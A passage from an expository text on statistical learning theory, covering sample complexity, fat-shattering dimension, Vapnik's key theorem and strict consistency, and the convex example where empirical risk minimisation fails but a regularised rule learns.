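| No hypothesis need be perfect | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |

Increasing confidence requires fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises ln(1/δ) only from 3 to about 14, while cutting ε from 10% to 1% multiplies d/ε by ten and d/ε² by a hundred.

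The d/ε in the first row comes from a variant of the coin-tossing proof, with a distribution that *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses to bound ordinary learners. One shattered point has probability 1 − 4ε, and d other "light" points share the remaining 4ε equally. Most examples land on the first point and tell the learner nothing about the labels of the light points. With at most d/(8ε) examples, the learner sees on average no more than half of the light points, so its expected risk is at least 4ε × ½ × ½ = ε. For 100 light points and ε = 0.01, 1,250 examples do not guarantee an expected risk below 1%.

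The extra factor ln(1/ε) for ERM took longer to understand. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trace the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. For some classes, no rule that always returns a member of H can avoid the factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), building on work by Hans Simon, removed the factor with a rule that may return a classifier outside H. Later authors studied simpler rules of this kind, including a majority vote of three ERM classifiers.

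In the agnostic case, the ε² arises because the learner may have to work out which label is more common at each of the d shattered points. At each point, this is like working out whether a coin with bias ε favours heads or tails, which takes about 1/ε² tosses.

For many classes, the number of examples needed still grows like 1/ε² when labels are free of noise but no hypothesis in H is perfect. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner that this happens for classes with infinite diameter, such as thresholds on a line. The diameter is the largest number of points on which two hypotheses disagree. A distribution can be spread over so many points that the learner almost never sees one twice, so labels that a biased coin fixed once per point look just like noise. If the diameter is a finite number K, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed VC dimension and confidence,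 up to logarithmic factors. A rule that achieves this runs ERM and then overrides its hypothesis with the stored label at every point in the sample.

### Predicting numbers instead of labels

When hypotheses predict numbers, such as a papaya's sweetness on a scale from 0 to 1, the definition of shattering needs a margin, a minimum distance by which the functions must lie above or below a reference value. The functions with values between 0.49 and 0.51 can lie above and below 0.5 in any pattern on any number of points, so without a margin this class would have infinite dimension. Yet the absolute loss (the distance between the prediction and the truth) of each function is always within 0.01 of the loss of the constant prediction 0.5.

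The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced into learning theory, measures the richness of a class at a chosen scale γ. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) define it as the largest n for which some points x₁, …, xₙ and thresholds r₁, …, rₙ meet the following condition. For each of the 2ⁿ ways to mark the points high or low, some function in the class is at least rᵢ + γ/2 at each point marked high and at most rᵢ − γ/2 at each point marked low. The same thresholds must work for every marking. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, this dimension equals the VC dimension at any scale up to 1. The class of all functions with values between 0.49 and 0.51 has infinite dimension at scales up to 0.02 and dimension 0 above that.

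A more useful class contains all functions from [0, 1] to itself whose slope is never steeper than 1. At scale γ, if these functions can take every combination of high and low values at two points, one of them must change by at least γ between the points, so the points lie at least γ apart. The dimension is therefore 11 at scale 0.1 and 101 at scale 0.01. It is finite at every scale but grows without limit as the scale shrinks.

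Noga Alon, Shai Ben-David, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and David Haussler proved in 1997 that uniform convergence holds for a bounded class exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. The argument again compares two samples, but counts functions as the same if they are close at every sample point. It replaces the growth function with the number of functions needed to come close to all the others. They showed that the logarithm of this number grows no faster than the square of ln m, which is slow enough for the exponential factor to bring the bound to zero as m grows.

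The coin-tossing proof also works for a class with infinite dimension at scale γ. We label each point of a very large shattered set 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. Any prediction between 0 and 1 at an unseen point has an expected absolute loss of ½. But the class contains a function that is high where the label is 1 and low where it is 0, and its average loss is at most ½ − γ/2. So for any fixed ε > 0, no rule can guarantee an excess risk below γ/2 − ε, however large the sample.

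The 1997 result lost a constant factor, since a finite dimension at scale γ guaranteed accuracy only to within 10γ or worse. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) removed this loss by proving that three conditions are equivalent for each γ: uniform convergence to within γ, learnability to within γ/2, and finite dimension at every scale above γ. Alon and colleagues then showed that if d is the dimension at scale γ, uniform convergence to within γ + ε takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, as it does for classifiers.

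### What the equivalence rests on

In the fundamental theorem, the step from uniform convergence to learnability holds for any bounded loss, because ERM succeeds wherever uniform convergence does. The converse, from learnability to uniform convergence, depends on the 0–1 loss. In classification, uniform convergence fails only if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. Suppose H shatters 2,000 points, and a learner sees 1,000 examples drawn uniformly from them and labelled by a hypothesis in H. At least 2^1000 of the labellings that H produces on these points have zero training error. One of them is right at every unseen point, and another is wrong at every unseen point and has a risk of at least one half. The learner cannot tell the two apart from the sample. The same argument works for any sample size, so in classification, learning fails whenever uniform convergence does.

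This works because any prediction a hypothesis makes at a point is wrong under the opposite label, and a class that shatters the point contains another hypothesis that predicts that label. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a very rich class of classifiers therefore always contains many hypotheses that fit the training set perfectly, so a learner cannot distinguish a single good hypothesis from the rest.

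With a different loss, one hypothesis may be the best on every possible example, and then the problem is learnable however rich the rest of H is. In the earlier problem, where a hypothesis is a finite set of numbers and the loss is 1 when the data point falls inside it, the empty set is the best hypothesis on every example. A rule that always returns the empty set learns that problem, although uniform convergence fails.

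The equivalence also holds for regression, because a prediction that lies above or below a threshold by a margin behaves like a label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the proofs usually reduce regression to classification. Vapnik's general setting allows the loss to be any bounded function of a hypothesis and an example, so it includes many problems that cannot be reduced in this way.

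## Vapnik's general setting and the equivalence he proved there

In classification and regression, an example consists of an input and a label, and a hypothesis predicts the label from the input. Vapnik's general setting needs only a set of possible examples, a class H of hypotheses, and a bounded loss f(h, z) for every hypothesis h and example z. The hypotheses need not be functions. As Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013) point out in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, only the loss connects them to the examples.

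| Problem | Example z | Hypothesis h | Loss f(h, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | a case with a yes/no label | a classifier | 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong, otherwise 0 |
| Regression | a case with a number attached | a function that predicts the number | squared difference between prediction and number |
| k-means clustering | a point | a set of k points, called centres | squared distance from z to the nearest centre |
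| Density estimation | a point | a probability density | −ln h(z) |

The last two problems have no labels. In clustering, suppose a grower wants two standard crate sizes for papayas and weighs three fruits, at 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 kg. With centres at 0.5 and 1.5, the fruits have losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the empirical risk is about 0.007. In density estimation, if the true density p belongs to H, it has the lowest risk, because the expected value of ln(p(z)/h(z)) under p is never negative. The densities in H must stay above some positive constant, since otherwise the loss is unbounded.

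Vapnik (1999) notes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that ERM is the method of least squares under the squared loss and maximum likelihood under the logarithmic loss.

The VC dimension of H is undefined when hypotheses do not label points. One can instead measure the richness of the class of loss functions z ↦ f(h, z), one for each h. If this class has finite VC dimension (for losses of 0 and 1) or finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, uniform convergence holds, so ERM learns the problem, by the 2ε argument. Vapnik also wanted to prove the converse, that ERM succeeds only where uniform convergence holds.

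### A hypothesis that beats all the others

The converse is false in its simplest form, and Vapnik (1999) gives the counterexample in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*. He starts with any class on which ERM fails and adds one hypothesis whose loss is lower than that of every other hypothesis on every example. ERM then picks the new hypothesis whatever the sample, and that hypothesis also has the lowest risk.

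For example, let H contain every labelling of the numbers between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 0.5 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose D is continuous and one of the labellings is always correct. For any sample, H also contains a labelling that is correct on the sample and wrong everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0.5 and its risk is 1, and ERM may return it. If we add to H a hypothesis that gives no labels and always has a loss of 0.4, ERM returns that hypothesis after a single example, with zero excess risk. The misleading labellings are still in H, so the largest difference between risk and empirical risk is still 0.5 at every sample size.

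Vapnik calls this trivial consistency. Adding one hypothesis hardly changes how rich a class is, but it can make ERM consistent when it was not before. Therefore, no condition on richness alone can identify exactly the cases where ERM is consistent. Vapnik wanted a theory that depended only on general properties of the class, so he strengthened the definition of consistency.

### Strict consistency and the key theorem

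For any number c, let H_c be the hypotheses in H whose risk is at least c. ERM is strictly consistent under D if, for every c that leaves at least one hypothesis,

lowest F_S(h) over H_c → lowest F(h) over H_c

in probability, which means that the chance of a difference larger than any fixed tolerance goes to zero as the sample grows. (Where no hypothesis attains the lowest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place.) So ERM's training error must be a good estimate of the best achievable risk even after someone removes all the good hypotheses.

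The labelling problem fails this test. Setting c = 0.75 removes the hypothesis that declines to label, along with every labelling that is wrong less than half the time. The lowest remaining risk is 0.75, but the lowest remaining empirical risk is 0.5 however large the sample, because the labelling that is correct only on the sample is not removed.

Strict consistency implies ordinary consistency. Let F* be the lowest risk in H, and suppose ERM returned a hypothesis with risk at least F* + ε. That hypothesis would belong to H_c for c = F* + ε, so the lowest empirical risk in H_c would equal the lowest in all of H. Strict consistency makes this improbable on large samples, because the lowest empirical risk in H_c is then close to F* + ε or higher, while the lowest in H is close to F*. ERM's risk and its empirical risk therefore both converge to F*, so ERM also generalises.

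Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the key theorem of learning theory in Russian in 1989 and in English in 1991. For a bounded loss, ERM is strictly consistent under D exactly when, for every ε > 0,

P( largest value of F(h) − F_S(h) over H > ε ) → 0

This is one-sided uniform convergence. It requires that no hypothesis look much better on the sample than it really is, but allows a hypothesis to look much worse.

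The proof is short, and *Subjectivity Learning Theory towards Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) gives its steps for a more general version of the theorem. Assume first that ERM is strictly consistent and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Choose a finite list of levels from 0 to 1, with neighbouring levels less than ε/2 apart. For each level a, strict consistency makes it unlikely that the lowest empirical risk in H_a falls more than ε/2 below the lowest risk in H_a. Because the list is finite, the union bound makes it unlikely that this happens at any level.

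Now suppose the empirical risk of some hypothesis h is more than ε below its risk F(h). Let a be the highest level that does not exceed F(h). Then h belongs to H_a, and its risk is less than ε/2 above a, so less than ε/2 above the lowest risk in H_a. Its empirical risk is therefore more than ε/2 below the lowest risk in H_a, which is the improbable event. For example, with ε = 0.1 and levels 0.04 apart, a hypothesis with a risk of 0.63 and an empirical risk of 0.50 belongs to the level 0.60, where the lowest empirical risk is then at least 0.10 below the lowest risk. With this spacing, only 26 levels need checking, even when the class of hypotheses is infinite.

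For the other direction, assume one-sided uniform convergence and fix c. We need to show that the lowest empirical risk in H_c is close to the lowest risk in H_c. Choose in advance one hypothesis in H_c whose risk is within ε/2 of the lowest. By the law of large numbers, its empirical risk is within ε/2 of its risk for large samples, with high probability, so the lowest empirical risk in H_c is at most ε above the lowest risk. If the lowest empirical risk were more than ε below the lowest risk, some hypothesis in H_c would have an empirical risk more than ε below its own risk, and one-sided uniform convergence makes that improbable.

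Maximum likelihood has its own version of the theorem. Vapnik calls the method nontrivially consistent if the lowest average loss converges to the lowest risk whichever density in H generated the data. When all the densities in H lie between two positive constants, nontrivial consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence under any one of the densities.

### One side or both

The two-sided uniform convergence in the earlier sections also requires that no hypothesis have an empirical risk much higher than its true risk. Vapnik argues that a learner who minimises empirical risk doesn't need this. The learner could miss a good hypothesis if its empirical risk were much too high, but the law of large numbers already makes this improbable for any one nearly best hypothesis.

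The problems from the first section in which a hypothesis is a finite set of numbers show the difference. Let D be continuous, and let the loss be 1 when the data point falls inside the set and 0 otherwise. Every hypothesis then has risk 0, so its empirical risk cannot be lower than its risk, and ERM is strictly consistent. Two-sided convergence fails because the set consisting of the sample has empirical risk 1. If the loss is instead 1 when the point falls outside the set, every hypothesis has risk 1, but the set consisting of the sample has empirical risk 0. One-sided convergence therefore fails and ERM is not strictly consistent, although its excess risk is zero.

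Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found exact conditions for both kinds of convergence. For two-sided convergence with bounded losses, the earlier condition holds with the number of labellings replaced by the number of loss functions needed to come within ε of all the others at every sample point. The average logarithm of this number, divided by m, must go to zero for every ε. For one-sided convergence, one may first replace each loss function by another that is never larger and whose mean under D is lower by at most δ. For every δ > 0, there must be replacements that bring the same ratio as close to zero as one likes. When the loss is 1 inside the set and D is continuous, the constant 0 can replace every loss function, since it has the same mean. The number of functions is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, whereas the original functions produce all 2^m patterns on m points.

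For classifiers, the distinction disappears if one rate must hold for every distribution. Swapping the two labels in D turns each loss into 1 minus itself, so a hypothesis whose sample loss was below its expected loss under D has a sample loss above its expected loss, by the same amount, under the swapped distribution.

### What the theorem covers

The key theorem holds for each distribution separately. With the earlier loss, which is 1 inside the finite set, ERM is strictly consistent under any continuous distribution. It is also strictly consistent under any discrete one, because the sample frequencies of all the points together approach their probabilities, so no finite set's empirical risk stays far below its risk. Mixtures of the two kinds behave in the same way, so ERM is strictly consistent under every distribution. But given 1,000 examples from a uniform distribution over a million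 numbers, ERM may return the set of all the numbers missing from the sample, which has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of at least 0.999. Larger samples fail in the same way on larger sets of numbers, as they did for the memorising rule. ERM therefore has no rate of convergence common to all distributions, although the rule that always returns the empty set learns the problem.

Villa and colleagues state a version of the theorem in which both properties hold at the same rate for every distribution. The same proof works because the list of levels depends only on ε. Vapnik's overview uses three measures of N, the number of labellings that H produces on a sample of size m, to distinguish the two kinds of guarantee for classifiers.

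| Quantity that, divided by m, must go to zero | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| average of ln N over samples from D | consistency under D, perhaps arbitrarily slow |
| ln of the average of N over samples from D | exponentially fast convergence under D |
| ln of the largest N on any m points | exponentially fast convergence under every distribution |

Each quantity is at least as large as the one above it. The last is the logarithm of the growth function, so its condition holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

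The theorem also applies only to ERM. It does not imply that other rules must fail on a problem, as the rule that returns the empty set shows.

Finally, the theorem concerns strict consistency, though this qualification is often omitted. In his book, Vapnik says he will drop the word "nontrivial" for simplicity. In a conference paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, he calls two-sided uniform convergence necessary and sufficient for the consistency of ERM, and the introduction by von Luxburg and Schölkopf also states the theorem for plain consistency. If consistency means that the excess risk goes to zero, this claim is false, as the hypothesis that declines to label shows.

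Vapnik concluded from the theorem that any analysis of ERM must be a "worst case analysis". He directed this at researchers who, around 1990, hoped for a theory of real cases instead. "Worst" here refers to the hypothesis whose risk most exceeds its empirical risk under a given D, not to the worst distribution. The conclusion is right for strict consistency, but it does not follow for someone who cares only about excess risk. Not all the exceptions are trivial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a convex problem in which ERM succeeds without one-sided uniform convergence, even though no hypothesis beats all the others.

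### Estimates other than the average

Uniform convergence concerns one way to estimate risk, the average loss on the sample. If another method estimated the risk of every hypothesis in H to within ε, the hypothesis with the lowest estimate would also have an excess risk of at most 2ε. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, ask when such a method exists.

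Their starting example is an infinite list of hypotheses whose losses are independent fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, so every risk is ½. In any finite sample, infinitely many hypotheses have a loss of 0 on every example, so at every sample size the sample average is wrong by ½ for some hypothesis. Anyone who knows that the losses are fair coin tosses can still estimate every risk perfectly without data, by always answering ½.

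In general, the learner knows a collection of distributions that contains D, and wants estimates whose largest error over the list of hypotheses goes to zero under each distribution in the collection, at a speed that may depend on the distribution. Devale and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever, for every ε, there is a countable list of candidate risk sequences such that each possible risk sequence is within ε of some sequence on the list at every hypothesis.

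Their method goes through the candidates in order and stops at the first one that agrees with the sample averages on the first m hypotheses, up to a margin of √(3 ln m / m) + ε. For m = 1,000, the margin is 0.144 + ε. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound make it very unlikely that the method rejects a candidate within ε of the truth. A candidate further away differs from the truth by more than ε at some hypothesis. Once the sample is large enough, that hypothesis is among the first m and the margin is narrow enough for the method to detect the difference. Repeating the search with ε = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on brings the error to zero.

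The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Devale and colleagues construct a collection that violates it and still allows estimation. They also prove that a countable union of collections that allow estimation allows it too, which settles Cohen and colleagues' conjecture for two collections.

This result depends on prior knowledge of D. Suppose instead that each coin in the list may come up 1 with probability either ¼ or ¾, in any combination. Any finite number of tosses leaves some chance of mistaking one kind of coin for the other, and among infinitely many independent coins such mistakes are practically certain. So for any estimator, some combination of probabilities keeps the largest error across the coins at ¼ or more, however many examples the learner collects.

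## A convex problem that can be learned, but not by minimising training error

The rule that always returns the empty set learns a problem on which ERM can fail, but only because the empty set is the best hypothesis on every possible example. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gives a less artificial problem, in which the best hypothesis depends on the distribution. ERM can still fail on it at every sample size, while other rules succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built their 2010 paper on the same example.

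The example is a stochastic convex optimisation problem. H is a closed and bounded set of points that contains the straight line between any two of its members. The loss is convex in h, which means that the loss at any point between two hypotheses is on or below the straight line joining their losses. It is also L-Lipschitz in h, which means that moving a distance r changes the loss by at most L·r. In a convex problem, a hypothesis that no small step can improve is already the best one, so if ERM fails here, it is not because the optimiser gets stuck.

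### A measurement missing from every record

Suppose a laboratory takes d measurements of each papaya and expresses each one as a deviation from a standard fruit. It then reports only some of them. An example is a pair (x, α), where x lists the d deviations, and αᵢ is 1 if the laboratory reports measurement i and 0 if it hides it. The learner looks for a point h at the centre of the distribution of x. The loss is the distance between h and x over the reported measurements only:

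f(h, (x, α)) = √( Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Both h and x lie in the unit ball, so ‖h‖ and ‖x‖ are at most 1. The loss is convex, and it is 1-Lipschitz because leaving out coordinates never increases a distance.

Now suppose that every papaya is exactly standard, so x is always 0, and that the laboratory reports each measurement of each fruit independently with probability 1/2. The best hypothesis is h = 0, which has risk 0. Any one measurement is hidden in all m examples with probability 2^−m. If d = 2^m, the probability that this happens to none of the measurements is (1 − 2^−m)^(2^m), which is below 1/e ≈ 0.368 for every m. So with probability above 0.63, some measurement j is hidden in all m examples, and the sample contains no information about it.

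Let eⱼ be the point with a 1 at coordinate j and 0 everywhere else. Its loss is 0 on every training example, because the laboratory never reported measurement j, the only one on which eⱼ differs from the papayas. ERM may therefore return eⱼ. A new example includes measurement j with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1, so the risk of eⱼ is 1/2.

With ten examples and 1,024 measurements, each measurement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being hidden in all ten examples, so on average exactly one is. The probability that at least one is hidden in all ten is 63.2%. If measurement 617 is hidden in all ten, for example, the hypothesis "a typical papaya is standard except that measurement 617 is off by 1" fits all ten papayas perfectly. With 10,240 measurements, the probability that at least one is hidden in all ten rises to 99.995%.

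In 1,024 dimensions, more examples soon fix this, because after 20 the probability that any measurement is still hidden is below 0.1%. To make ERM fail at every sample size, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use infinitely many coordinates. H is then the unit ball of a Hilbert space, which here means all infinite sequences of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. For any m, infinitely many coordinates stay hidden with probability 1, and ERM may return eⱼ for any of them. It may also return points with higher risk. A point of length 1 spread equally over two hidden coordinates has a risk of 0.60, and the risk approaches 0.71 as the point is spread equally over more of them.

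Unlike the coin-tossing proof for classification, this example uses a single distribution on which ERM fails at every sample size, and only ERM and similar rules fail. Uniform convergence also fails in the dangerous direction, because the empirical risk of eⱼ underestimates its true risk by 1/2.

### A unique minimiser that is far from the best

ERM could still succeed by breaking ties well. The origin also has zero training error, and a rule that picked the shortest of the empirical minimisers would return it. To remove this way out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss:

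0.01 · Σᵢ 2^−i (hᵢ − 1)²

The new loss is still convex, and its Lipschitz constant is about 1.02. The term is strictly convex, so each sample now has exactly one empirical minimiser ĥ.

This minimiser has length 1. If it were shorter, its value at a hidden coordinate j would be below 1, and a small increase there would reduce the extra term without changing the distance to any training example. On a fresh example, the distance from ĥ to the papaya is √(Σ αᵢĥᵢ²). The sum lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the sum. The average of the sum is half of Σ ĥᵢ², which is 1/2. So the risk of ĥ is at least 1/2, whereas the origin has a risk of 0.01, and the excess risk of ERM is at least 0.49 at every sample size.

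Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, point out that this construction has two weaknesses. The dimension has to be exponential in the sample size, and some hypotheses with a low risk have a training error that is above the minimum by only an exponentially small amount. This gap is tiny even with ten examples. In half of all samples of that size, the first hidden coordinate is number 710 or later. The extra term has a weight of 2^−710 or less there, so the training error of the origin is less than 10⁻²¹⁵ above the minimum. The two values would be indistinguishable on a computer that stores 16 significant digits. Burla and Livni's own construction has neither weakness.

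### Adding a penalty

The problem is nevertheless learnable, and this was the starting point for the 2009 paper. In 2003, Martin Zinkevich studied a learner who meets convex Lipschitz losses one at a time and must choose a hypothesis before seeing each. He showed that the learner's average loss can stay within order 1/√m of that of the best fixed hypothesis, even if an adversary picks the losses. Averaging the learner's successive hypotheses gives a rule with an excess risk of order 1/√m under every distribution.

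Sridharan (2012) gives such a rule for the hidden-coordinate problem in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*. The rule starts at the origin and takes one step of size 1/√m down the slope of the loss on each example in turn. If a step leaves the ball, the rule shrinks the point back to length 1. At the end it returns the average of all the points. Along a hidden coordinate the only slope comes from the tiny extra term, so the rule hardly moves in that direction. In optimisation, this approach is called stochastic approximation and ERM is called sample average approximation (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*).

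It looked as though learning from one example at a time had some advantage over minimising an average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the advantage lies elsewhere, in regularisation. Their rule looks at the whole sample at once and returns the hypothesis in H that minimises

G_S(h) = F_S(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖²

for a suitable λ > 0. Zinkevich's algorithm, they note, amounts to an approximate way of solving the same penalised problem.

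The penalty helps because it makes the minimiser stable. Without it, suppose ERM has returned eⱼ, and we replace one training example with a fresh one. Half the time the new example reveals coordinate j, so eⱼ no longer minimises the training error. ERM may then jump to eₖ for another hidden coordinate k, which is √2 away from eⱼ however large the sample is.

To bound how far the penalised minimiser can move, we need one property of G_S. Subtracting (λ/2)‖h‖² from it leaves a convex function, which makes G_S λ-strongly convex. The value of such a function at any point is above its minimum by at least λ/2 times the squared distance from the minimiser. Let S′ be the sample S with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′, let ĥ minimise G_S, and let ĥ′ minimise G_S′. The two objectives differ only in one example, so

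G_S(ĥ′) − G_S(ĥ) = [G_S′(ĥ′) − G_S′(ĥ)] + [f(ĥ′, zᵢ) − f(ĥ, zᵢ)]/m + [f(ĥ, zᵢ′) − f(ĥ′, zᵢ′)]/m

The first bracket is at most 0, because ĥ′ minimises G_S′. Each of the other two brackets is at most L‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖, because the loss is L-Lipschitz. The left-hand side is at least (λ/2)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖² by strong convexity. Therefore

(λ/2)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖² ≤ (2L/m)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖, and so ‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖ ≤ 4L/(λm)

(Strong convexity also makes the first bracket at most −(λ/2)‖ĥ′ − ĥ‖², and using this would halve the bound.) Since the loss is L-Lipschitz, replacing one example changes the loss on any example z by at most 4L²/(λm). The argument does not use the dimension of H or any measure of its richness.

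A small excess risk follows in two steps. First, ĥ′ does not depend on zᵢ, so its loss on zᵢ, averaged over samples, equals its average risk. This is also the average risk of ĥ, because S and S′ have the same distribution. The loss of ĥ on zᵢ is a training loss, and it differs from the loss of ĥ′ on zᵢ by at most 4L²/(λm). Averaging over all m positions shows that the risk of ĥ exceeds its empirical risk by at most 4L²/(λm), on average over samples.

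Second, the training error of ĥ is nearly as low as that of the best hypothesis h*. If B is the largest length in H, then

F_S(ĥ) ≤ G_S(ĥ) ≤ G_S(h*) ≤ F_S(h*) + λB²/2

The average of F_S(h*) over samples is F(h*), because h* does not depend on the sample. Adding the two steps gives

average excess risk ≤ λB²/2 + 4L²/(λm)

A larger λ makes the rule more stable but pulls it further from the best hypothesis. The bound's two terms are equal when λ = (L/B)·√(8/m), which makes the bound LB·√(8/m). For the hidden-coordinate loss, with L = B = 1, this is 0.089 for 1,000 examples and 0.028 for 10,000. The bound holds in infinitely many dimensions and under every distribution, so the problem is learnable. With this λ, replacing one example moves the penalised minimiser by at most √2/√m, whereas the ERM solution can move by √2.

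Burla and Livni stress that the penalised rule is not an ERM. Its training error may exceed the minimum by up to λB²/2, which is of order 1/√m. Since this bound goes to zero as m grows, the rule is an asymptotic ERM.

### Why a cap on the norm does not do the same job

In many familiar methods, a penalty on ‖h‖² is a convenient substitute for a cap on the length of h. Support vector machines penalise the squared length of a linear classifier, and the lasso similarly penalises the sum of the absolute values of a linear predictor's coefficients. In these methods the loss depends on h only through a single weighted sum of its coordinates, with weights that come from the example. For such losses, uniform convergence holds over any ball of fixed radius, in any number of dimensions, and the guarantee for the penalised method comes from uniform convergence over the capped class.

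The hidden-coordinate loss depends on h through all the visible coordinates separately, and capping the norm of h does not give uniform convergence for this loss, however small the cap. In a ball of radius r, the point r·eⱼ has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of r/2 at every sample size.

Running ERM in a smaller ball, with a radius r chosen in advance, does not solve the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with two distributions. If x is always 0, ERM may return r·eⱼ, which has an excess risk of r/2. If x is always e₁, the best hypothesis is e₁ itself, with a risk of 0. Every hypothesis in the smaller ball differs from e₁ by at least 1 − r in the first coordinate, which is visible half the time, so its risk is at least (1 − r)/2. The larger of r/2 and (1 − r)/2 is at least 1/4, so for any r, ERM can have an excess risk of at least 1/4 under one of the two distributions.

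The penalised rule handles both with the same λ. When x is always 0, the origin has zero training error and zero penalty, so the rule returns it. When x is always e₁, the point t·e₁ has penalised training error p(1 − t) + (λ/2)t², where p is the fraction of examples that show the first coordinate. If λ is at most p, this falls as t rises from 0 to 1. With 1,000 examples, λ is 0.089 and p is close to 0.5, so the rule returns e₁ exactly.

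For any one sample, ERM with a cap at some radius returns the same hypothesis as the penalised rule. That radius is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so we cannot know it before seeing the data.

The difference between the two kinds of loss also explains why the example does not contradict the equivalence for classification and regression. A convex method for classification needs a loss that is convex in h whichever label is correct. According to the 2009 paper, this essentially forces the prediction to be linear in h, which is the case where uniform convergence holds.

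### ERM can succeed without uniform convergence

The penalty so far belonged to the learning rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider the problem in which it belongs to the loss. The new loss is

g(h, (x, α)) = f(h, (x, α)) + (λ/2)‖h‖²

with a fixed λ. Risk and empirical risk now both include the penalty, and plain ERM on the new problem is the penalised rule from before. The stability argument applies unchanged. Because ERM now minimises exactly the quantity that defines the risk, the term λB²/2 disappears and the average excess risk is at most 4/(λm). For λ = 1/2 and 1,000 examples, this is 0.008.

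Yet uniform convergence still fails. Let x always be 0, and let j be a coordinate that stays hidden throughout the sample. For any t between 0 and 1, the empirical risk of the point t·eⱼ is only the penalty, λt²/2. Its risk is t/2 + λt²/2, because the coordinate is visible in a fresh example with probability 1/2. The difference is t/2, which equals 1/2 at t = 1, whatever the sample size.

Statisticians often repair a failed uniform convergence argument by considering only hypotheses whose risk is close to the lowest, since a good rule will end up choosing one of these. That does not work here. The table gives the values for λ = 1/2, where the lowest risk is 0, at the origin.

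| Distance t from the best hypothesis | Risk | Empirical risk, at every sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0525 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.005025 | 0.000025 |

The hypotheses in the table get closer to the best one from row to row, but almost none of their risk shows up in the sample. At t = 0.01 the empirical risk is about 200 times too low. Restricting H to hypotheses with a risk below some tolerance therefore still leaves a gap between risk and empirical risk nearly as large as the tolerance.

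ERM still succeeds because the penalty does not depend on the data. Moving a distance t along a hidden coordinate adds t/2 to the true error. This increase is missing from the training error, but the much smaller penalty λt²/2 remains and is enough to make the origin the minimiser.

It is enough only if the optimiser is accurate. Suppose a rule's training error is within η of the minimum. With λ = 1/2, the rule may return t·eⱼ with t = 2√η, whose excess risk is √η + η. To guarantee an excess risk of about 0.01, it must therefore come within 0.0001 of the lowest training error. Under uniform convergence, coming within 0.01 would be enough, because stopping within η of the minimum adds at most η to the excess risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that for strongly convex Lipschitz losses in general, it adds at most order √η.

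The bound on ERM's excess risk holds on average over samples, and a good high-confidence version took much longer to prove. The simplest method, Markov's inequality, divides the average bound by the permitted probability of failure δ, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% makes the bound 50,000 times larger. The 2009 paper left open whether ln(1/δ) could replace 1/δ, in which case the same increase in confidence would make the bound less than five times larger. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) proved such a bound, of order L²·ln(m)·ln(1/δ)/(λm), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*. They had to use stability because uniform convergence fails here even among near-optimal hypotheses. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) have since removed the factor ln(m) in *Algorithmic Stability I*.

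### What this means for Vapnik's theorem

Vapnik's key theorem makes one-sided uniform convergence necessary for the strict consistency of ERM. In the last example, one-sided uniform convergence fails because the empirical risk of t·eⱼ is lower than its true risk, but ERM is still consistent, at the same rate for every distribution. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ERM is not strictly consistent there.

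Suppose λ = 1/2 and we remove every hypothesis whose risk is below some c between 0 and 1/2. The point t·eⱼ with t = 2c has risk c + c², so it stays in the class, and its empirical risk is c². The lowest remaining empirical risk is therefore at most c² at every sample size, while the lowest remaining risk is at least c. For c = 0.2, these bounds are 0.04 and 0.2. Strict consistency would require the lowest empirical risk to converge to the lowest risk as the sample grows, so it fails here.

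Ordinary consistency only requires ERM to prefer the origin, whose empirical risk is 0, to the hypotheses whose risk is at least c. ERM does so as long as the lowest empirical risk among them stays above 0, even if that is far below their true risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that strict consistency is too strict, because it excludes the trivial cases that Vapnik had in mind but also convex problems in which no single hypothesis is best for every distribution. For example, with λ = 1/2, the origin is the best hypothesis when x is always 0, but when x is always e₁, the origin has a risk of 0.5 and e₁ has a risk of only 0.25.

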